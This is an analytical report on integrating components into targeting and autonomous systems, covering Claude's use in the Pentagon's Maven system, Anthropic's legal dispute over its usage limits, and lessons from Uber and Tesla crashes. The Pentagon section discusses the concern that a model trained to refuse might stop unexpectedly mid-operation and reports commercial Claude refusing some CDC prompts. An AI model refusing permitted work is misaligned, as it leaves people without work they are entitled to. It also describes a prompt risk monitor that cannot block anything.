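Refusal also has less effect when the customer can build a substitute. CSIS notes that Ukrainian forces cannot influence how DJI develops the Mavic, while local firms redesign their FPV drones to meet the forces' needs. China's ban on selling key drone components to Ukraine also shaped this local industry. By 2024, 96.2% of the drones that Ukraine's armed forces used came from domestic producers. That figure understates the Mavic's importance, since one Mavic can fly many missions and most FPV drones fly only one. But it suggests that Ukraine could do without a reluctant supplier, though with some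 drawbacks.

Ukrainian module makers willingly supply Ukraine's forces and have found ways to keep Russian forces from using their products. The VGI-9, one of the most widely used targeting systems, requires a PIN before each mission, so a Russian soldier who captures the drone cannot use its targeting functions. Companies also encrypt their software, because an enemy can copy the hardware within weeks. These protections restrict who can use a module, but not what an authorized user attacks. The open-source vision code that the modules use cannot be protected this way, because anyone who downloads it can delete an access check.

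## A commercial language model inside a military targeting system

Anthropic, the American company that makes the language model Claude, went further than Ukraine's module makers by trying to limit by contract what authorised military users could do with Claude. From late 2024 Claude was part of Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software for finding and striking targets. In 2026 the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits, labelled the company a national security risk and replaced Claude with other companies' models.

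### The parts of Maven and who supplies them

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, became the project's integrator soon afterwards. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the resulting software in detail, drawing partly on unpublished Palantir documents. The software reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites a Pentagon official's figure of over 100,000 by September 2026.

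The process begins with computer-vision models, which search satellite and drone images for possible targets, label what they find and put a yellow box around it on the user's screen. From 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles intelligence from maps and images, was responsible for producing these models.

Palantir's platform then combines the detections with radar, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces and civilians on one live map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources for its version in 2024.

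When a user selects a target, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The user compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel, then picks one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same sensors. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this had previously taken "about eight or nine systems", with people moving detections between them by hand.

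Claude was the last system to be added. In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Claude to classified networks through its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which connects language models to the rest of its software. Users can question an assistant in ordinary language or have it analyse documents they upload. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the geospatial agency, said that language models can also find patterns in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action.

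| Part | Main supplier | What it passes on | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Labelled detections | Whether the label is right |
| Data fusion | Palantir | One live map | Which target to pursue |
| Target management and strike options | Palantir | A ranked list of weapons | Which weapon to use, and whether to strike |
| Language model | Anthropic, then its rivals | Answers, patterns and suggested plans | Whether to rely on them |

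By this account, a person selects every target and orders every strike, so Maven is not an autonomous weapon system. Software still determines much of what that person sees. An analyst can reject a yellow box around the wrong truck, but is less likely to notice a school bus that the software failed to label. CSIS asserts that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour or judgement, but gives no error rates to support this. Its description of a strike also omits the legal review and the no-strike list check that Air Force doctrine requires. Staff may well do both outside the sequence shown in public demonstrations.

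### The first day of the war with Iran

According to CSIS, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran, ten times what was possible before Maven. CSIS names no source for either figure.

A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but people could have spent longer on each. Fifty teams working in parallel could have spent 72 minutes per target, and armed forces can prepare many targets before a war starts. The total is therefore not enough to judge how much control people had. That would require knowing how long they spent on each target and how often they rejected the software's proposals.

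It doesn't show how many strikes hit the right target, either. When a strike goes wrong, an investigator has to find out whether the error began with an outdated record, a wrong label, a misleading answer from the language model, or a mistake by the person who approved the attack. Different organisations are responsible for each, and Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude.

There is less evidence for Claude's part in the war than for Maven's. Officials have described Maven's functions on the record, and Palantir has published demonstrations. Accounts of Claude's use in Iran, and in the earlier operation to capture Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, come from press reports. A court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) confirms only that the Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 "in connection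 with various military operations".

### How much Claude contributed

The highest estimate of what language models add comes from an anonymous official at the geospatial agency, quoted in the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The official said language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Targeting would be 50 times faster if those gains multiplied, but the figure for Iran is only a tenfold increase in targets struck. Both claims could be true because speed and the number of targets are different measures, but the Iran figure does not support the fivefold claim.

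Better evidence suggests that most of the improvement came before Claude. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 people. Exercises are easier than war, but Claude is unlikely to explain much of the reduction in staff, because Palantir did not announce its partnership with Anthropic until November 2024.

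Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, offered a simpler explanation. He said that before such software, staff spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If a task took 100 hours, software that cut the gathering from 97 hours to seven would make the whole task ten times faster without a language model. Cukor's percentages are probably a rough impression, but they show how much a shared map could achieve.

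The Pentagon's behaviour suggests that it valued Claude. At a meeting in February 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, praised its "exquisite capabilities" and threatened to obtain it without restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government. But the military later moved Maven to other models. In October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar had a commercial reason to say so. Even if his claim is true, it shows only that another language model could replace Claude, not that Maven would work as well without one.

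The surrounding system probably mattered more to the campaign than Claude did. Claude was a late addition to a system built on years of work on data, image recognition and organisation.

### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the history, most of which neither side disputes. The military used a version of Claude called Claude Gov, under looser terms than commercial customers get. It could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". These terms did not prevent the use of Claude in Maven, where people choose the targets.

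The Pentagon accepted this arrangement for a long time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for general AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the bans on autonomous killing and mass domestic surveillance. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

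On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk" and forbade military contractors to do any business with it.

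The formal paperwork followed on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official leading the negotiations, emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all Pentagon systems within 180 days.

### How the two rulings relate

Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, heard the challenges to Trump's ban, to Hegseth's order to contractors, and to the label as applied under Section 3252, a procurement law. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the label as applied under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

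The courts diverged from the start. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the other label, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. As a result, MeriTalk reported, Anthropic could not take part in Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies, and contractors could use Claude except in their Pentagon work.

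On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Section 3252 concerns the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. Only the claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers failed entirely.

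On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other label by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably after Anthropic refused to allow the two uses, and rejected the claim of retaliation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The court found "ample support" for the label (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson, who had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, dissented.

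The second ruling did not overturn the first, because the D.C. Circuit does not hear appeals from San Francisco and was applying a different law. The government appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, which put that appeal on hold while the D.C. Circuit decided its case. Read together, the rulings allow the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but they do not allow it to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic, or other agencies to enforce Trump's ban.

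The courts disagree about why the government acted. Lin attributed its measures to Anthropic's public statements, while the appeals court attributed the label to Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms. On Lin's view, another supplier that refused a term and criticised the Pentagon in public could lawfully lose only the business. Under the appeals court's ruling, refusing the term can itself help to justify the label.

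On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November.

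### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's argument on weapons was mainly about reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be, and said he based this judgement on knowledge of how the models behave and fail. An integrator would normally want a developer to warn it about a component's limits. Permitting "all lawful uses" does not address the warning, because a lawful use can still be beyond the model's abilities.

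Amodei argued that a promise to obey the law would leave some surveillance unrestricted, because AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to cover. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The company objected on moral grounds as well, saying that dropping the limits would betray its founding purpose.

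Anthropic denied that it wanted to run military operations. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, said the company had never objected to a particular operation, and repeatedly offered to help move the military to another supplier.

Anthropic also could not have enforced the limits by technical means. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model it has delivered to the Pentagon, or read the prompts. Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. This lack of access and control weakens the accusation that Anthropic held a veto, but it also weakens the limits, since the company might never have learned of a violation.

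### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon's central argument was that Congress, the courts and an elected president decide what the armed forces may do, and that a company that adds its own prohibitions takes a share of that decision without answering to voters. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that if Anthropic's technology was part of sensitive military systems, the military needed full access to it. The argument has force even for people who don't share the administration's hostility to Anthropic, because few people would want a missile manufacturer to decide which lawful wars its missiles could be used in.

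Officials also feared delay. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. The court record contains no other evidence that Anthropic wanted an approval role, and Anthropic could see the exception as a concession. But if an urgent operation came close to one of the limits, a commander might still have had to wait for the company's permission.

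Michael cited a second incident, in which an Anthropic executive raised a concern with a software vendor about the use of Anthropic's technology during a military operation. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. It is not known whether the executive's concern was about ethics, the law or Claude's ability to do the task.

The Pentagon's technical argument changed during the case. In March, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government later dropped this claim and argued that Anthropic might train its own moral and policy judgements into a future version without telling anyone. The appeals court still took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing an operation to fail.

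That worry has some basis. Anthropic has no off switch, but training can lead a model to refuse requests. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners worked out a fix. Signing the "all lawful uses" clause would not have removed such refusals, because they come from training rather than the contract. The Pentagon can look for them when it tests each new model before approving it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The technical argument would therefore also apply to Anthropic's replacements, and only the Pentagon's distrust of the company set Claude apart.

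The Pentagon's best practical argument is that depending on one supplier is risky, even if the supplier is trusted. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael as saying that relying on a single model was a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", because any supplier might fall behind its rivals. A military that depends on one company is also vulnerable if that company goes bankrupt, has technical failures or changes its policies. This is a good reason to sign contracts with several suppliers, which the Pentagon could have done without calling one of them a security risk.

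### Taking Claude out

Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, and until 2026 it supplied all of Maven's language-model functions. Michael said that he could not simply turn on other models, because connecting software to those protected systems takes a lot of work. That gave Anthropic a strong bargaining position for a time. In Spera's terms, Anthropic was the only supplier of one component, so its refusal could have blocked any capability that needed it.

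The position did not last. Three competitors, including OpenAI and Google, agreed to supply models for classified networks. The 180-day removal period ended on 1 September. On 10 September Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said Maven and Palantir's other work had moved "months ago". Lin's orders had left the Pentagon free to change suppliers.

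Maven was probably among the easier systems to change because Claude was connected through AIP. Palantir says its software can work with many different models, all of which can take and return text. But a replacement that fits the interface may still behave differently, as with detectors that share a message format. It may interpret an ambiguous report differently or make up facts in different circumstances, and instructions that staff refined for Claude may work less well with it. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. User preference and speed are not measures of accuracy, so these remarks do not establish whether the replacements are as safe in a targeting system.

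Anthropic's refusal ended Claude's part in Maven but did not take language models out of targeting, just as Google's departure in 2018 did not end Project Maven. The refusal still allowed Anthropic to keep limits it believed necessary, and the dispute made the issue public. There is no evidence here that the Pentagon has used another model for either purpose Anthropic ruled out. But a single supplier's limits bind the military only until it can find a substitute, which took months in this case.

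Some of Claude's contribution may be impossible to remove. Defence contractors had built Claude into their products to varying degrees, and some had used it to create products that do not contain it. Their trade associations told Lin's court that members faced a "compliance crisis" because nobody had explained which rules applied to work Claude had helped produce. A company can disconnect a model quickly, but if the model helped write a program two years ago and nobody recorded which lines, the company may have no practical way to identify or remove them.

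## How combined systems fail, and how engineers check them

Testing Maven's interface alone would not reveal whether Claude's replacements behave differently from Claude. The best public evidence on how mismatches between components cause harm comes from road crashes, because American investigators publish long reports on serious ones. Two of those crashes involved technology from more than one company, and investigators did not find that a part had broken in either.

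### Uber's test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car came with Volvo's own collision avoidance system, which could warn the driver and brake for pedestrians, but it was off that night because Uber's cars disabled it whenever Uber's system was driving.

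The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported two reasons for this. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each could misinterpret the other's signals. The car's brake module was also designed for a single source of automatic braking, and Uber had added a second, so the module had no way to choose between them if both sent braking commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. The car missed her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph before hitting her in the other three. The system would probably have done somewhat worse in reality, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and the real car was travelling at about 44 mph, slightly above the 43 mph limit of Volvo's pedestrian braking. Even so, she would probably have had a much better chance with the system on.

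Both companies knew about the conflict between their systems. Uber responded by removing a layer of protection and relying on the person in the driver's seat. After the crash, it changed the frequency of its radars and agreed with Volvo on which braking commands take priority. Nine months later the two systems were running together on public roads, which suggests that the conflict was not very hard to fix.

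### Tesla and Mobileye

In 2016 a Tesla Model S drove into the side of a truck turning left across a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The car was using Autopilot, which keeps a set speed and steers within a lane but requires the driver to watch the road. Neither the driver nor the software braked. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path.

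Mobileye, which supplied the image recognition, responded that automatic emergency braking at the time was meant for rear-end collisions, and that its own products would detect crossing vehicles from 2018. Tesla replied that Autopilot was its own design, built from dozens of components, and that since January its software had braked for anything blocking the road, provided the radar also detected it. Electrek's *Tesla elaborates on Autopilot’s automatic emergency braking capacity over Mobileye’s system* quotes both statements. So Tesla had already added software to extend the system beyond what Mobileye's part could recognise, but the system still could not handle this truck.

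The road-safety regulator, NHTSA, found no defect. No manufacturer it surveyed had designed emergency braking for crossing traffic in cars up to model year 2016. Mobileye stopped working with Tesla in 2016, and its chairman, Amnon Shashua, said in an interview carried by Fortune (2016) that Autopilot was "not designed to cover all possible crash situations".

Engineers across the industry knew about this limit, but drivers may not have. In its owner's manual, Tesla correctly told drivers to use automatic steering only on highways with entry and exit ramps. The road in Florida had ordinary junctions, but nothing in the car enforced the restriction, so the driver could use Autopilot there at up to 90 mph.

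### Writing the assumptions down

The usual remedy is a *contract* for each component, which lists what the component assumes about its inputs and surroundings and what it guarantees in return. If a detector has assumptions A₁ and guarantees G₁, and a planner has A₂ and G₂, then according to *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) an engineer can join them when

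G₁ ⇒ A₂

meaning that whatever the detector guarantees is enough to satisfy what the planner assumes. As long as A₁ holds, the planner's guarantee then holds too.

*A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle whose perception program is guaranteed to detect the cars at an intersection correctly, assuming visibility is not poor. The program breaks this contract if it misses a car on a clear day, but not if it misses one in fog. In that case, the fault lies with whoever let the vehicle drive in fog.

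The car industry has a version of this for parts that a supplier develops without knowing what vehicle they will go into. Its safety standard, ISO 26262, calls such a part a *safety element out of context*. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, explains the procedure. The supplier assumes what safety requirements a future vehicle will place on the part, builds the part to meet them, and lists in a safety manual the conditions under which they hold. The integrator must check these assumptions against the real requirements and make sure that every condition is met. If there is a mismatch, the integrator has to add other safety measures or find another part. The chip maker Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* likewise makes the integrator responsible for verifying and fulfilling every assumption.

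Writing assumptions down also makes bad ones easier to spot. Uber's software did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. A contract would have had to include something like "pedestrians cross only at crosswalks", and Uber's test drivers, who routinely met jaywalkers, could have pointed out that this was false.

But a contract only helps if someone acts on it, and ZVEI warns that integrators easily overlook the work these parts require of them. An entry reading "rear-end collisions only" would have shown that crossing trucks needed another solution, but Tesla presumably knew that already, and the entry would not have provided that solution.

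Guarantees are harder to write for learned components, because no engineer can state exactly which images a neural network will classify correctly. One solution is a *perception contract*, which gives a range of outputs that the network might produce in each actual situation. Engineers then prove that the vehicle stays safe for every output in that range. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) notes that researchers have built such contracts from data for lane-keeping and automated landing, and have used them to prove, for example, that a car stays in its lane. The proof holds only if the network's outputs stay within the range, and they can fall outside it in conditions that the data did not cover.

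Most published work is less careful than that. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin collected 423 assumptions from 104 research papers on machines controlled by software. They found that researchers rarely stated their assumptions in a precise, testable form. Assumptions about sensing and perception were often vague, and those about neural networks frequently went unstated. These papers offered formal guarantees, so an integrator who downloads a vision model for a cheap drone should probably expect its assumptions to be stated even less clearly.

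### Errors along a chain

Small errors accumulate when one program depends on another. Suppose a vehicle's software has four stages that are right 98%, 97%, 95% and 99% of the time, and a mistake at any stage spoils the result. (All the detector and stage percentages from here on are illustrations, not measurements of real products.) If the mistakes are independent, the whole chain is right

0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.894

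or about 89% of the time, which is worse than any single stage. Independence makes little difference in this example. If no two mistakes ever coincided, the result would be 89.0%, and if they overlapped as much as possible it would be 95%, the score of the weakest stage. The length of the chain makes more difference: 20 independent stages at 99% each give only 82%.

This arithmetic treats each stage as simply right or wrong, and real chains can fail in subtler ways. Uber's radar detected the woman in Tempe 5.6 seconds before impact, early enough to stop. What went wrong was the way the later stages used that detection, as the NTSB's timeline makes clear:

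| Seconds before impact | Software's label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's way |
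| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

Each time the label changed, the software predicted the woman's path without using her earlier positions, although it had recorded them. As a result, she usually appeared to be standing still. The labels were wrong, but a planner can avoid a moving object without knowing what it is, provided it has the object's track.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but withheld braking for one second, during which the car travelled about 19 metres. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. A weakness in perception had thus led to a planning rule that made late detections more dangerous. After the delay, the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently, because Uber had reserved full braking for collisions the car could still avoid.

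Engineers can reduce such failures by passing more information between stages, and by testing the whole system from sensor to brakes instead of scoring each stage separately. Uber's revised software kept an object's history when its label changed, accounted for jaywalkers and removed the delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman.

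That is encouraging but weak evidence, since Uber had revised the software after studying this crash. The company also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45. That result doesn't show how often the new version would have braked needlessly at the old speed.

### Detectors that fail together

A second pedestrian detector helps only when it catches pedestrians that the first one misses. If each detector misses 5% of pedestrians and the misses are independent, both will miss only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of pedestrians. If they always miss the same pedestrians, the joint miss rate remains 5%.

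Most real pairs are probably somewhere in between, because difficult conditions affect both. Suppose it is foggy 10% of the time, and each detector misses 41% of pedestrians in fog and 1% otherwise. Each still misses 5% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, the joint rate is

0.1 × 0.41² + 0.9 × 0.01² ≈ 1.7%

which is almost seven times what the simple multiplication suggests.

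Developers at different companies may have trained their components on the same public images or retrained the same open-weight model, and an integrator may have no way to find out. Engineers can also be too quick to assume that components will fail independently. In an example about programs that generate code automatically, ZVEI treats running two of them and comparing the results as strong protection, because it considers the same failure in both unlikely. That is reasonable for two programs with different designs, but less reasonable for two AI models that learned to program from the same examples.

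How the integrator combines the detectors' answers matters as well. If each also raises a false alarm for 1% of harmless objects, and all their errors are independent, the options are:

| Rule | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Use one detector | 5% | 1% |
| React if either detects something | 0.25% | 1.99% |
| React only if both do | 9.75% | 0.01% |

When Tesla's camera could not classify an object, the car braked automatically only if the radar also detected it. This rule reduces unnecessary braking, but it means that a failure in either sensor can prevent the car from braking when it should. According to Tesla, the car in Florida did not brake because of the trailer's high white side combined with a radar reflection that resembled an overhead sign. If so, an ordinary truck caused problems for both sensors, even though they work very differently.

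The best remedy is to use components with different sensors, training data and suppliers, and to count how often they fail on the same case. Volvo's collision avoidance would have been a fairly independent backup for Uber's software, which makes the decision to switch it off look worse. But even those two systems had radars that could interfere with each other.

Showing that joint failures are rare takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that two detectors jointly miss less than 0.25% of pedestrians, a tester needs about 1,200 independent trials with no joint misses. The trials also need to resemble real use. If fog is the likely cause of joint failures, 1,200 trials in sunshine would provide very little evidence that those failures are rare.

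### When targets become rare

Repurposing a detector can make its alarms far less trustworthy without changing the detector at all. Take one that finds 95% of military vehicles and raises a false alarm for 1% of civilian ones. If a fraction p of all the vehicles it examines are military, the chance that an alarm is correct is

0.95p / (0.95p + 0.01(1 − p))

If a detector flags 95% of military vehicles and 1% of other vehicles, its reliability depends on how common military vehicles are. About 99% of the vehicles it flags are military when half of all vehicles are, but only about 9% when one in 1,000 is. In a city with 100,000 vehicles, 100 of them military, the detector would find 95 of the military vehicles and raise 999 false alarms.

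A developer who tested the detector on equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles could accurately report that 99% of its alarms were correct. An integrator who relied on that figure in the city would mistake about ten civilian vehicles for targets for every real target found. Scout AI's drone found its truck on open ground, which is close to the easy end of this range, while the city in Russell's example is at the hard end.

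The false-alarm rate can also rise. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* (2025) points out that armoured vehicles and howitzers are easy to recognise because little else resembles them. But both armies now rely on civilian vehicles for much of their transport near the front, and a drone would struggle to identify these as military unless it detected uniformed soldiers getting in. Calibre Defence also relays Ukrainian observer Serhii Flash's account of seven V2Us circling a village and diving at cars and people in its marketplace. The account does not establish whether software or a person chose those targets.

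An integrator can make the detector require stronger evidence before raising an alarm. For 90% of alarms to be correct when one vehicle in 1,000 is military, the false-alarm rate has to fall from 1% to about 0.01%, assuming the detector still finds 95% of targets. Requiring two independent detectors to agree would achieve this, but the pair would miss almost 10% of targets. If both detectors mistake the same delivery vans for military trucks, however, requiring agreement removes few false alarms, and the share of alarms that are correct falls back towards 9%.

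Verifying such a low false-alarm rate would take a test on roughly 28,000 civilian vehicles without one false alarm. The integrator also has to know how common targets are where the weapon will operate. This can change from one street to the next, and the army may have sent the drone to find it out.

### People who stop checking

Both crashed cars had someone in the driver's seat whose job was to catch the software's mistakes. In Tempe, the operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down towards the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving, and looked up about one second before impact. In Florida, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in total. ETSC's *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation* summarises the NTSB's view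 that the driver relied too heavily on the automation.

The circumstances of the crash made carelessness likely. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one so that it could run more cars. It rarely checked the videos of its operators, but it still caught 18 others using their phones in the ten months or so before the crash.

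More reliable software can make this problem worse. People soon learn to double-check or ignore a detector whose alarms are wrong nine times in ten. They have much less reason to check one that is right 99 times out of 100, even though the remaining alarm may be a bus the software has misidentified. If a reviewer catches 90% of those errors, only one alarm in 1,000 leads to a mistake. If fatigue or time pressure cuts the catch rate to 20%, eight in 1,000 do, although the software has not changed. A reviewer who sees only the image that misled the software may also be misled by it.

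After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car and began monitoring their attention in real time. Tesla shortened the time drivers could keep their hands off the wheel before getting a warning. These measures can establish that someone's hands or eyes are in the right place. It is harder to measure whether a person approving military targets has really considered each one, and a system that forces them to slow down loses some of the speed the military bought it for.

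### Responsibility split among suppliers

After the Florida crash, Mobileye described the limits of emergency braking and Tesla described the design of Autopilot. Both statements may have been accurate, but neither company accepted responsibility for the combined system.

This attitude seems to be common. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Most recognized that AI might do harm, but many thought that preventing it was the job of someone earlier or later in the chain. One engineer, who had built a translation demo from existing components, did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework and said that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Another compared himself to someone whose machines make pipe that a customer turns into gun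 barrels.

Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that each engineer can ignore how the others work. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but it also makes it seem normal not to know how the software will be used. The technical lead of a company that built virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad that colleagues dealt with customers, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects", though he also said his company vetted its buyers. People whose work was closer to a finished product felt they had more control.

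The sample was small and came partly from personal contacts, so it cannot show how many engineers think this way. Their reasoning has some merit, because the maker of a general-purpose tool often can't foresee its uses. But if everyone reasons like this, nobody takes responsibility for a danger that exists only in the combination. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that suppliers may withhold what they know about risks for commercial reasons.

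Poor records make it hard to work out afterwards what happened. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which each company can plausibly blame another. One remedy is to set out in advance who is responsible for what, as *What's my role?* (2024) proposes for safety-critical AI. Those responsibilities would have to cover the connections between components as well as the components themselves, and usually only the integrator could take responsibility for the connections.

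### Drone boats off California

A more recent failure involved military boats from competing companies. In July 2025, during a US Navy test off California, an uncrewed boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix the software, another ran into its side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, identified the makers as Saronic and BlackSea. In a separate test weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The support boat's captain was thrown into the water but survived.

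An anonymous person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents arose from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. That would make them integration failures in the strict sense, but the explanation comes from this one source, and the Navy and both boat makers declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit later paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. L3Harris said it stood behind its product, and the pause does not prove that its software was at fault.

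Three months before the collision, the Navy had publicised a successful demonstration of the software that controlled BlackSea's boats. Fabey reports in *UNITAS 25 provides lessons for integrating unmanned systems in hybrid fleet* that, after a large multinational exercise that autumn, the American admiral in charge said integrating so many autonomous systems had been the most difficult part. The Navy does not appear to have published a technical account of either accident, so other integrators can learn very little from them. They can learn more from Uber's radar conflict because the NTSB explained it publicly.

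### Analysing the whole system

Safety engineers have long known that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, a practical counterpart to Spera's theorem. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that AI developers have yet to learn this. Many organisations estimate risk by multiplying the failure probabilities of individual components, often accepting the manufacturers' figures without checking them. The result is usually tiny, so they ignore the risk. The calculation leaves out how the components affect one another, and the people who maintain and operate them.

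Hazard analysis of the whole system starts with the losses engineers want to prevent, such as a pedestrian's death. They work back from these to the hazards, the states of the system that could lead to those losses. They map who or what controls each part, including operators and managers, and ask how each command could go wrong. ZVEI lists useful prompts for software, such as "too late", "not at all" and "unintended activation". Finally, the engineers redesign the system so that it cannot enter a hazardous state, or add something that brings it out of one.

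An analyst could have asked when Uber's car might receive no order to brake. Volvo's braking system was off, and Uber's withheld braking for the first second of an emergency. During that second, braking depended on one operator, who also had to record events on a tablet. The analyst could have found this gap on paper, without knowing how often any component failed, but Uber had neither a safety division nor a formal safety plan at the time.

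Engineers who asked the same questions about Ukraine's drones would find that nobody can call them back once they have locked on in heavy jamming. Better target recognition would make a wrong attack less likely, but operators still could not call off an attack after lock-on.

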